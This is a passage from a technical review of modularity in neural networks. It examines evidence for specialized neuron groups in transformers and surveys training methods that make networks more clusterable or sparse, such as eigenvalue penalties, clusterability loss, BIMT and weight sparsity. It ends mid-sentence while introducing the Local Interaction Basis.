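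They also trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply while accuracy on the others changed little, so the networks had weights that mattered almost exclusively to one class. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found few class-specific groups of neurons, which is compatible with this result because neurons that serve many classes can still have some connections that serve only one.

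### Expert-like groups in transformers

Most neurons in a transformer are in its feed-forward layers, which are small MLPs between the attention layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers divide these neurons into groups called experts, and each input uses only some of the experts. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked whether ordinary transformers contain similar groups. In a T5 language model with 700 million parameters, 90 percent of inputs activated fewer than 5 percent of the feed-forward neurons.

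In one study, researchers divided each feed-forward layer into groups of 32 neurons, either by similar incoming weights or by how often neurons were active together. A small added network then predicted which groups each input would need, and the model skipped the others. Models that used only 10 to 30 percent of their feed-forward parameters at a time kept over 95 percent of their original performance. Grouping by joint activity worked best. This shows that neurons tend to be active in predictable sets, but a set can be useful for saving computation without having a job that a person could name.

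A follow-up, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), looked for such jobs. The researchers tested how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems about word meanings, facts and language tasks. They then counted the groups in T5 that contained significantly more of the best-predicting neurons than expected. For word meanings, 34 percent of the groups qualified, compared with 25 percent when the researchers divided the same neurons at random. For facts, the figures were 21 and 6 percent, and for language tasks, 12 and 1 percent. Comparing the groups with those in an untrained model would have been misleading, because even random groups of trained neurons often passed the test.

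When the researchers added noise to the top tenth of the groups in the last four layers, the model did no better than guessing. The groups were clearly important, but it was unclear whether they did distinct jobs, because accuracy also fell on tasks not used to select them. Experts can also be trained to specialize, as in *EMO* (2026), where sets of experts came to match subject areas.

### Tests on large language models

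A more recent paper, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provides better evidence of distinct jobs in larger models. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers to estimate how much each neuron mattered, and kept the top 0.1 percent. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains.

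They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the altered problem and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective, lowering accuracy by 20.4 percent within their domain and by less than 0.5 percent outside it. Social reasoning neurons had the smallest effect on their own domain, where accuracy fell by 7.9 percent, compared with 2.0 percent elsewhere. GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, so the finer divisions probably reflect more than differences in vocabulary.

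This is good evidence that different kinds of task depend on different neurons, but the domains are not fully separate modules. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 percent, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict. The researchers also selected neurons by task, so their results don't show that these neurons form clusters in the weights, or that anyone could find them without choosing the tasks first.

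Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used no predefined tasks in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text and estimated which neurons most influenced the predicted next word for each. They linked neurons that were influential together unusually often and divided the resulting graph into communities. On new text, they tested whether removing a community changed the prediction, and whether the prediction stayed the same when they kept the community but switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers.

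After "an", one community promotes words that begin with a vowel. Of the 20,339 texts on which it passed these tests, 99.7 percent ended in "an". The researchers measured changes in the prediction with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In a separate sample of texts ending in "an", removing six of the community's neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers gave 0.053. These ten were the same six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all texts. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so testing neurons individually would have missed their importance.

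Other communities handle plurals, closing brackets, copying names from earlier in a text, and multiplication. Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3 percent of new texts, and the contributions of at least 12 layers for 3.3 percent. Here people could often describe a group's job, but they did so by examining the texts on which the group mattered.

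Shilov and colleagues built their graph from influence on predictions rather than from weights, so it is unknown whether clustering the weights would find the same groups. The closest result from weights is Wang's community of 30 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The community's job was recognizable because it contained all the model's known induction heads.

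## Training networks to be more clusterable

In most ordinarily trained networks, an average cluster sends more than half of its connection weight to other clusters. Researchers have therefore changed training to produce clearer clusters. Some penalize connections between clusters, some start from weights that already form clusters, and some penalize connections more generally or limit their number. Less direct methods include noise that grows with activity, as in Qian and colleagues' experiments, and separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons in recurrent networks.

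### Penalizing the eigenvalues

A graph divides easily into k groups if the kth eigenvalue of its normalized Laplacian is close to zero. In 2021, Filan and colleagues used this fact by adding the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, with a weight of 0.1, to the training loss. The first eigenvalue is always zero, so low values for the next three favour a network that divides into four groups.

Training needs to know how each eigenvalue responds to a small change in each weight. Let f be the eigenvector, scaled so that Σ dᵢfᵢ² = 1. If the eigenvalue λ is distinct from the others, a small increase in the edge weight between neurons i and j changes it at the rate

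∂λ/∂wᵢⱼ = (fᵢ − fⱼ)² − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²)

Edge weights are absolute values, so the derivative with respect to a network weight changes sign when that weight is negative. In the six-neuron network with two tracks, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 and every fᵢ² is 1/8. The eigenvalue changes at a rate of 0.45 with the weight of an edge between the tracks and −0.05 with the weight of an edge within one. Lowering the eigenvalue therefore weakens edges between the tracks nine times as fast as it strengthens edges within them.

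The derivation of this gradient in the 2021 paper's appendix omits half of the effect that a weight has on its neurons' degrees, so anyone who reimplements the method should derive it afresh. For example, a graph of two neurons joined by one edge has eigenvalues 0 and 2 whatever the edge's weight, so the gradient should be zero, but the printed formula gives a nonzero value. That formula would still weaken edges between groups, and the paper doesn't say whether the training code used it.

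The penalty also needs the normalization described earlier, so that training can't lower the eigenvalues just by rescaling neurons.

Computing eigenvalues was slow, so the researchers tested the penalty only on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They later found that a coding problem had caused most of the slowness. Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks, and each network was compared with 50 shuffles.

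| Training | n-cut | Average of shuffles | Networks that beat all their shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 | 95.7% |
| No penalty, after pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, after pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the share of weight that leaves an average cluster from 59 to 46 percent. But the average n-cut of the shuffled networks also fell, by 1.12 compared with 1.60 for the unshuffled ones, so about 70 percent of the improvement remains when the weights are randomly rearranged. The penalty must have changed the sizes of the weights, perhaps by concentrating them in fewer connections, and that alone makes a network easier to divide. The rest of the improvement comes from how the weights are arranged, and it is enough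 to give seven of the ten networks a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

Before pruning, the penalized networks were less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty increases both absolute and relative clusterability, but the claim about relative clusterability holds only after pruning.

The paper also describes the loss of accuracy as small. The penalty did not reduce accuracy before pruning, but after pruning the error rate was 10.4 percent with the penalty and 6.6 percent without it. The penalized networks therefore made over 50 percent more mistakes on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning.

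Two features of the experiment make the result even harder to interpret. The researchers penalized the eigenvalues that matter for four clusters but computed the n-cuts with 12, so the n-cuts don't directly measure the division that the penalty encourages. They also describe the rescaling only as part of the penalty. If the comparison networks weren't rescaled, some of the difference in n-cut could come from the rescaling.

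### Starting from clustered weights

Filan and colleagues' second method changes only the initial weights. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of c tags, then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by a factor β below 1 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1).

For the MLPs, c was 10 and β was 0.6, so weights between neurons with the same tag were multiplied by 4.6 and the others by 0.6. About a tenth of the weights between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of a weight stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). The share of hidden-layer weight within tags rises from about 10 to 46 percent before training begins.

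The table compares networks that started this way with the ordinary networks from the main experiments, without regularization. Each n-cut is an average over five networks.

| Network and data | Pruned? | Ordinary start | Clustered start | Shuffles of the clustered-start networks | Clustered-start networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | No | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 | 5 |
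| | Yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.88 | 8.75 | 10.02 | 5 |
| | Yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 | 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | No | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 | 5 |
| | Yes | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | No | 10.64 | 10.57 | 10.66 | 5 |
| | Yes | 10.38 | 10.36 | 10.03 | 0 |

In pruned MLPs trained on MNIST, the share of weight that leaves an average cluster fell from 74 to 48 percent, with no meaningful loss of accuracy (98.3 percent compared with 98.4). Shuffled versions of these networks scored almost the same as shuffled versions of ordinary networks, so nearly all of the gain comes from how the weights are arranged. Most of the gain from the eigenvalue penalty does not.

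The method did little for CNNs. The small ones improved slightly, and none of the five VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 was more clusterable than all its shuffles, before or after pruning. This was a weaker test than the one on MLPs, because the researchers used a β of 0.8 for the CNNs, which puts only 28 percent of the weight within tags at the start, compared with 46 percent for the MLPs. They also report failing to make CNNs clusterable with the penalty, but give no figures.

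The MLPs could have low n-cuts without having learned to use the blocks, because pruning alone could preserve the blocks. If the starting weights of a hidden layer are drawn uniformly between two limits and 90 percent of them are pruned without any training, weights within tags would make up about 87 percent of the surviving connections and 97 percent of the surviving weight, because they start out so much larger.

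Unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the blocks have specialized, either. The hidden neurons of a layer are interchangeable before training, so one random assignment of tags suits the task as well as another. After training, the blocks might perform different functions, or they might all have learned similar ones.

Filan and colleagues did not publish the n-cuts of these networks before training or any test of what the blocks do. A useful experiment would record how much weight stays within the original tags throughout training, then switch off each block and compare the damage with the damage from switching off random groups. The side-by-side digits would be a good task because they have two separate halves.

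### A loss for fixed clusters

With the eigenvalue penalty, the groups of neurons form during training. A simpler option is to choose the groups in advance and penalize the weights between them. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) presented this idea at a workshop as "enmeshment loss". *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) renamed it "clusterability loss" and extended it to language models. The July 2025 version of the latter preprint is titled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*.

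The method divides the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into equal blocks, usually four, in the order in which they happen to be stored. Training then minimizes

ordinary error − λ × (sum of C over the chosen matrices)

where C is the share of squared weight inside clusters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also tried starting from clusters found by spectral clustering, but the small initial advantage did not last. This makes sense in a network that starts from random weights, where the neurons of a layer are interchangeable. Ordinary training for a while before switching on the penalty made no difference either.

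If S is the sum of all squared weights in the matrix, the derivative of C with respect to a weight w is 2(1 − C)w/S if w is inside a cluster and −2Cw/S if it is between clusters. Each step therefore shrinks the weights between clusters in proportion to their size. Calculating these derivatives doesn't require eigenvectors, so the method takes little enough compute to use on models far larger than Filan and colleagues' test networks.

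It also separates the blocks effectively. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly while every penalized matrix became completely clusterable. In Pythia-70m, two epochs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) raised C from 0.60 to 0.98 for two clusters and from 0.12 to 0.95 for eight. In GPT-2 small, the researchers increased each layer's clusterability until performance began to suffer. The matrices leading into the feed-forward neurons could generally become more clusterable than those leading out. The researchers also fine-tuned a roughly one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions.

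These values need some caution because C is a property of one matrix. A transformer whose feed-forward matrices have separate blocks can still mix information between those blocks through attention and the residual stream. Rescaling neurons can also raise C, and Golechha and colleagues describe no normalization to prevent it. However, because the blocks are fixed and equal in size, training can't achieve a high C by putting every neuron into a single cluster.

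### From specialized clusters to smaller circuits

The workshop paper claimed that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the labels of CIFAR-10. The first 2025 version repeated the claim and gave examples. The July version found no obvious specialization but kept the claim about smaller circuits.

Golechha and colleagues tested for specialization by switching off clusters in a small CNN. They silenced all but one of the four clusters to see whether the remaining one was sufficient for recognizing a class, and silenced a single cluster to see whether it was necessary. One cluster seemed both sufficient and necessary for deer, and another for trucks. A third recognized ships and helped with aeroplanes and birds, and the researchers suggested that all three classes have a pointed front.

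High accuracy on one class in the first test doesn't show that a cluster can recognize that class, because a cluster that labels every image "ship" gets every ship right. Checking for this would require the number of other images given the same label. The researchers also state that the network was over 95 percent accurate on every class. That figure probably refers to training images, since the network is a CNN with one convolutional layer and Filan and colleagues' much larger VGGs reached only about 90 percent on CIFAR-10's test images. If so, some of the apparent specialization could be memorization.

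The tests on GPT-2 small have a different problem. The researchers took examples that the full model got right and counted how many of its four clusters failed on each when used alone. All four failed on about 30 percent of the examples in the ordinarily fine-tuned model, compared with about 1 percent in the clustered model. This doesn't show that the ordinary model needs all four clusters for these examples, which is one reading in the paper, because two together might be enough.

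For many examples in the clustered model, only one cluster failed, so any of the other three was sufficient. This suggests redundancy more than division of labour. It might also mean that the silenced neurons hardly mattered, because the rest of the transformer was still running. Neither explanation supports specialization, so the later version's more modest claim fits these results better.

Clustered networks also had smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers used an automated procedure to repeatedly remove connections that didn't contribute to recognizing that class, then counted the remaining parameters. The circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61 percent more parameters than those in clustered networks.

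Part of the reduction is probably automatic. If four equal blocks don't interact, three-quarters of the weights in the matrix are close to zero, and the procedure can remove them at once. To show that clustering helps beyond this, the comparison should include networks that are equally sparse but have no blocks.

### Counting linear regions

Golechha and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect modular networks to be simpler. Whether a ReLU neuron is on or off depends on the input, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons the network is a linear function. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into regions and applies one linear function in each. A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Golechha and colleagues argue that splitting the layer into modules replaces this bound with a sum of one term per module, leaving far fewer regions.

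The numbers of possible patterns in each module should be multiplied rather than added, because any pattern in one independent module can occur with any pattern in another. A layer of four neurons split into two modules of two neurons has 4 × 4 = 16 possible patterns, the same as without modules, while adding would give 8.

Splitting a layer into modules can reduce the number of regions into which it divides its input space. Suppose one module has two neurons that read only the input x₁ and switch on at 0 and 1, and a second module does the same for x₂. Each module divides its own axis into three intervals, so together they divide the plane into 3 × 3 = 9 rectangles. Four neurons that read both inputs can draw four lines in any direction, which divide the plane into at most 11 regions. The modular layer's 9 is much closer to 11 than to the 6 that adding the modules' intervals would give.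 If there are four inputs, two for each module, the difference disappears because both kinds of layer can produce all 16 on/off patterns of the four neurons.

The sum is still a useful measure when the output just adds the results of the two modules, because an analyst can then describe each module's three intervals separately, without looking at the nine rectangles. In that case, modularity makes the network easier to describe without making its function much simpler.

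A second argument in the same paper is about how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer, which limits how many features the layer can represent at once. This number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so several small modules together fit far fewer such directions than one large layer. Adding up the modules' counts is correct here, provided each feature stays inside one module. Separate blocks in a single weight matrix don't guarantee this, because later layers can still use a direction that spans several blocks.

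### Charging for the length of connections

Clune and colleagues' simulated evolution produced modular networks by penalizing connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the idea to ordinary training. In a standard network, swapping neurons within a layer doesn't change the error or the usual penalties, whereas in a brain longer connections require more resources. They suspected that this difference explains why brains are more modular.

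Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), gives every neuron a position. The neurons of a layer lie in a row, and the rows lie one above another. Each weight adds a cost of

λ × length × |weight|

where the length is A times the horizontal distance between the two neurons plus a fixed vertical distance. If A is zero, every connection between layers has the same length and the formula becomes ordinary L1 regularization. In the experiments on formulas, A was 2 and the vertical distance was 0.1. A connection straight up therefore costs 0.1 per unit of weight, while one that also crosses half the width of the layer costs 1.1, or 11 times as much.

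Gradual adjustments alone can leave two neurons that work together stuck at opposite ends of a layer, because moving the connection means passing through worse solutions. Every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with the neuron in its layer that gives the largest reduction in cost. Neurons keep all their connections when swapped, so the swaps don't change what the network computes.

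The results are easy to check when the task has a known structure. One network was trained to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two separate parts, each connected only to the inputs in its formula. Another was trained to calculate √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one of its layers, only one neuron remained active, and its activation closely tracked the sum under the square root. On a similar task, L1 regularization alone produced a sparse network with no visible modules.

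A third network learned to add numbers modulo 59 and formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, so modules with separate wiring can still depend on each other for a correct answer. Each module probably contributes part of the evidence. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting, but if each module could solve the task alone, the remaining two would still be right.

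The modules also depend on the starting weights. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to these weights noticeably changed the later layers of the trained network. Other random starting weights gave different numbers of modules, although usually an odd number. An analyst who understands one such network therefore can't assume that another will have the same modules.

BIMT reduced performance on some tasks. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, while it stayed at 100 percent on a simple classification task, modular addition and a permutation task. Error rose by about 30 percent on one set of formulas, eightfold on another and elevenfold on a third, although it remained small in absolute terms. The largest test was an MNIST classifier and the only transformer had two layers, so the method is untested at the scale where interpretability is hard. Liu and colleagues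 also judged modularity by eye, without calculating n-cut or Q or comparing their networks with shuffled versions.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty on length to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions to take. It also proposes ways to extract the modules and characterize what they do without relying on a picture of the network.

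### Weight-sparse transformers

A network can also become easier to understand if it has very few connections, whether or not they form groups. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

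The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still perform it while every other component was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same error on the training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

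The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the mark the model writes.

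A second circuit detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and the prediction was correct. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the circuit.

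These small circuits are not clusters. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. In the bracket circuit, six components have 283 connections, almost all of which serve other purposes. A partition that put such a circuit in its own group would cut most of the group's connections and have a poor n-cut. Extreme sparsity makes it possible to trace a computation, but does not isolate it from the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

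Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, however, making a model wider improved both its performance and its interpretability.

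They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, so these results are preliminary.

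*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models in the comparison, including Pythia-70m.

### What each method gains and costs

| Method | Largest model tested | Main gain | Cost |
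|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty | MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons | n-cut of 5.51 instead of 7.11 after pruning | Test accuracy of 89.6% instead of 93.4% |
| Clustered starting weights | VGG, but clearly effective only in MLPs | n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88 after pruning on MNIST | No clear loss of accuracy |
| Clusterability loss | Gemma with about a billion parameters | C above 0.94 in Pythia-70m; circuits about 38% smaller in a small CNN | Little or none reported |
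| BIMT | MNIST classifier and a two-layer transformer | Visible modules that match known formulas | Half a point of accuracy on MNIST; up to 11 times the error on formulas |
| Weight sparsity | Transformers with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

The methods that take the least compute have the weakest evidence of better interpretability. Clustered starting weights and the clusterability loss both impose blocks that are unrelated to the task, and it seems that networks can have these blocks without each one performing a distinct function. The eigenvalue penalty lets groups form during training, but nobody has tested what those groups do.

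The clearest explanations of what networks compute came from BIMT and weight sparsity. Both methods put pressure on every connection to be removed, so the connections that remain tend to be ones the task needs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues mostly chose tasks whose structure they already knew, and Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple to explain by hand. Still, the results suggest that removing unnecessary connections helps an analyst more than dividing the neurons into blocks. Testing this directly would require comparing networks with and without blocks, matched for accuracy and number of remaining weights.

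## Whether neurons are the right unit to group

A partition puts each neuron in exactly one cluster, so it can only separate two functions if they use different neurons. If single neurons serve several functions, a network could consist of separable computations and still have no distinct groups of neurons. Csordás and colleagues addressed this by grouping weights instead of neurons. Other researchers now look for separate directions in the space of a layer's activations, or for separable parts of its weight matrices, rather than relying on individual neurons or weights.

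### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables, such as a stimulus's motion and colour. Many artificial neurons behave this way too. This can happen even in a layer with plenty of neurons, if each signal is spread over many of them. A signal then corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of activation across the layer. Two signals with different directions can remain separable even if they use exactly the same neurons.

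In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the two activations. Reading the layer along one feature's direction gives 1 if that feature is active and −0.5 if either of the others is. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so the network can read each feature correctly as long as only one is active at a time.

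When two signals are spread over two neurons, a change of coordinates can separate them. It cannot give each of three features in superposition its own coordinate, because two neurons provide only two dimensions.

### Two functions rotated across two neurons

A six-neuron network can show how a modular computation produces dense weights. The network copies its inputs x₁ and x₂ to its outputs y₁ and y₂. The obvious solution uses one middle neuron for each signal, with weights of 1 within each signal's track and 0 between the tracks. Dividing the network into these two tracks gives an n-cut of 0.

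Now suppose the middle neurons instead compute

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

and the outputs recover the signals as

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

The network computes the same function, but all eight of its weights now have an absolute value of about 0.71. The two-track partition has an n-cut of 1, which is the chance level, and no other partition into two clusters has a lower one. Shuffling the weights doesn't change the n-cut, because the graph ignores signs and all the edges have equal weight, so the network has no modules by any test based on the n-cut.

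Switching off single neurons gives the same impression. Removing h₁ changes the outputs to (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2, so both are wrong. But x₁ affects the middle layer only along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together, and x₂ only along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Removing the first direction sets y₁ to zero and leaves y₂ unchanged. Removing the second does the reverse.

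The example works because its middle neurons are linear. With ReLUs, the same mixing would need biases or extra neurons, as in the earlier example of noise that grows with activity.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a test. They take the activations h of one layer and apply a matrix Q, which gives new coordinates z = Qh. They assign some of these coordinates to function A, some to function B and the rest to a residual. The test has three levels, which differ in what Q may do:

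- **Reordering** only changes the order of the neurons, so each coordinate is still a single neuron.
- **Rotation** allows any new set of perpendicular axes. This is enough to separate the two signals in the example above.
- **A general linear map** can also stretch and skew the space, provided the change is reversible. This can separate signals whose directions are not perpendicular.

Every reordering is a rotation (apart from possible reflections), and every rotation is a general linear map, so the lowest level that separates two functions shows how they are arranged. The researchers limit the condition number, the ratio of a map's largest stretch to its smallest, to keep general maps from distorting the space too much.

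They learn Q in two ways. For recurrent networks trained on known tasks, they train Q together with two linear readouts. One readout must produce the correct answers to task A using only A's coordinates, and the other must do the same for task B using only B's. Image and language models have no such pair of tasks, so the researchers use examples that share one property and differ in another. For example, an image and a repainted version of the same scene should be close together in the content coordinates, while two different scenes painted in the same style should be close together in the style coordinates.

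### Double dissociation in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have long used double dissociation as evidence that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain. In a double dissociation, damage to one part harms the first function and spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. Either result alone would be weaker evidence, because the harmed function might just be more fragile.

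Saha and colleagues apply this test by setting one function's coordinates to zero at every time step, converting the result back to neuron activations and letting the network continue. Their index is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative.

One set of ten networks took moving coloured dots as input and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a context signal. The networks were about 87 percent accurate on both tasks. Removing the motion coordinates lowered accuracy to 50.8 percent on motion and 83.6 percent on colour. Removing the colour coordinates lowered accuracy to 55.8 percent on colour and 84.6 percent on motion. These averages give intended losses of 0.364 and 0.314 and unintended losses of 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing between two answers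 gives 50 percent accuracy, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here.

The researchers also trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks at once and compared two tasks with no obvious shared computation. One task was to point away from a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Answers within 36 degrees of the target counted as correct, so a random answer would be right a fifth of the time. The networks scored above 95 percent, so an index near 0.8 is close to perfect.

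| Network and tasks | Neurons selected by activity | Best reordering found | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two of 11 tasks | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two of 11 tasks | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | – | near 0 | about 0.28 |

In the network with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, 74 percent of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, and switching off these selective neurons gave a clear dissociation. In the tanh network, only 30 percent of neurons were that selective, and switching them off did too much damage to the other task, but rotations and general maps still separated the two tasks. A researcher who examined only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the tanh network had no separable functions.

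The softplus row also shows that the search is imperfect. Every rotation is a valid general map, so the best general map must score at least as well as the best rotation, but the search found a general map scoring only 0.70 and a rotation scoring 0.73. The indices therefore measure how much separation the search found, and better maps may exist.

The separation is also incomplete. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72 percent, so these networks have two separable parts plus a residual that both tasks use.

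### Images and sentences

For image models, the test set was 100 scenes, each rendered in 100 styles. The researchers counted how many of each image's 99 nearest neighbours shared its style, using either the style coordinates or the content coordinates. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the style coordinates gave only 1.1 times as many style matches as the content coordinates under the best reordering, 7.2 times as many under a rotation and 16.1 times as many under a general map. The corresponding ratios for content matches were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other architectures showed the same pattern, but in the ResNets even general maps gave ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.25.

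The language experiments tried to separate grammar from meaning. Training used 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, plus generated sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. In GPT-2 XL, reordering the neurons did not separate the two. Under a general map, ranking by the meaning coordinates put a grammatical match first 5 percent as often as ranking by the grammar coordinates did. Ranking by the grammar coordinates put a match in meaning first 21 percent as often as ranking by the meaning coordinates did. Paraphrases often share words, which makes matches in meaning easier to find, but the grammatical matches had few words in common.

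The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociation "under subspace ablation", but only the recurrent networks were tested by removing coordinates and measuring performance. The image and language results are based on nearest neighbours. They show that a layer contains separable information about two properties, but not that the model uses that information separately. Saha and colleagues name removing the content coordinates and testing object recognition as a next step.

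In their motion and colour networks, an older method found the single direction that best predicted each variable. These directions explained about 77 percent of the variation in motion and 76 percent in colour. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which shows that a direction can carry information that the network does not need.

The researchers also compared the coordinates with brain scans. Style coordinates better predicted activity in early visual areas, and content coordinates better predicted activity in areas involved in recognizing objects. This makes the division into style and content more plausible as a description of the information, but it does not test how the model uses that information.

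### Whether the maps find structure or create it

Training the maps uses information about the two functions, and a general map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable parameters. Training might therefore produce a separation that has little to do with how the network works. The paper reports several controls for this.

For each motion and colour network, the researchers tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned map, but in random directions. Their average index was 0.0009, while the learned maps in this comparison averaged 0.261. New maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010. In the image model, shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios close to 1. Flexibility alone doesn't produce the effect.

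As expected, the method did not separate tasks that overlap. When the two tasks were a comparison of stimuli and the same comparison with a delay added, the best index for any general map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. Results were similar for a version that required the network to ignore some stimuli. These results are also evidence against the possibility that the method succeeded elsewhere only because removing a task's coordinates erased the input signal that identifies the task. Each of the 11 tasks has its own signal, so under that explanation the overlapping tasks should also have dissociated.

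The controls make it likely that the maps in the recurrent networks reflect real structure. The controls for the image and language models are less convincing, partly because none of them uses an untrained network. Repainting an image changes its colours and textures, so style and content may already be partly separable in the pixels. An untrained image model might preserve that separation, in which case training did not create it. Some of the learned image maps also had condition numbers around 10,000, so they could enlarge very faint signals enough to dominate the distances between images. Rotations cannot do this, so their smaller ratios are safer evidence.

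Even a real separation shows less than a partition of the network would. The method tests whether two functions the researcher already knows about can be separated, so it would not reveal a function nobody thought to look for. It also uses the activations of one layer at a time, not the weights. A low index for neurons and a high one for directions are therefore not direct evidence about clusterability, although they suggest why clusters of neurons might be absent.

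### The Local Interaction Basis

If modules can be groups of directions rather than groups of neurons, any weight matrix can be made to look perfectly modular, even a random one. A singular value decomposition gives new axes for the matrix's inputs and outputs, such that each input axis connects to only one output axis. The axes are only informative if something else constrains them, such as having to suit both the layer before and the layer after.

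Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, chose axes according to how layers affect each other. Their method has three steps:

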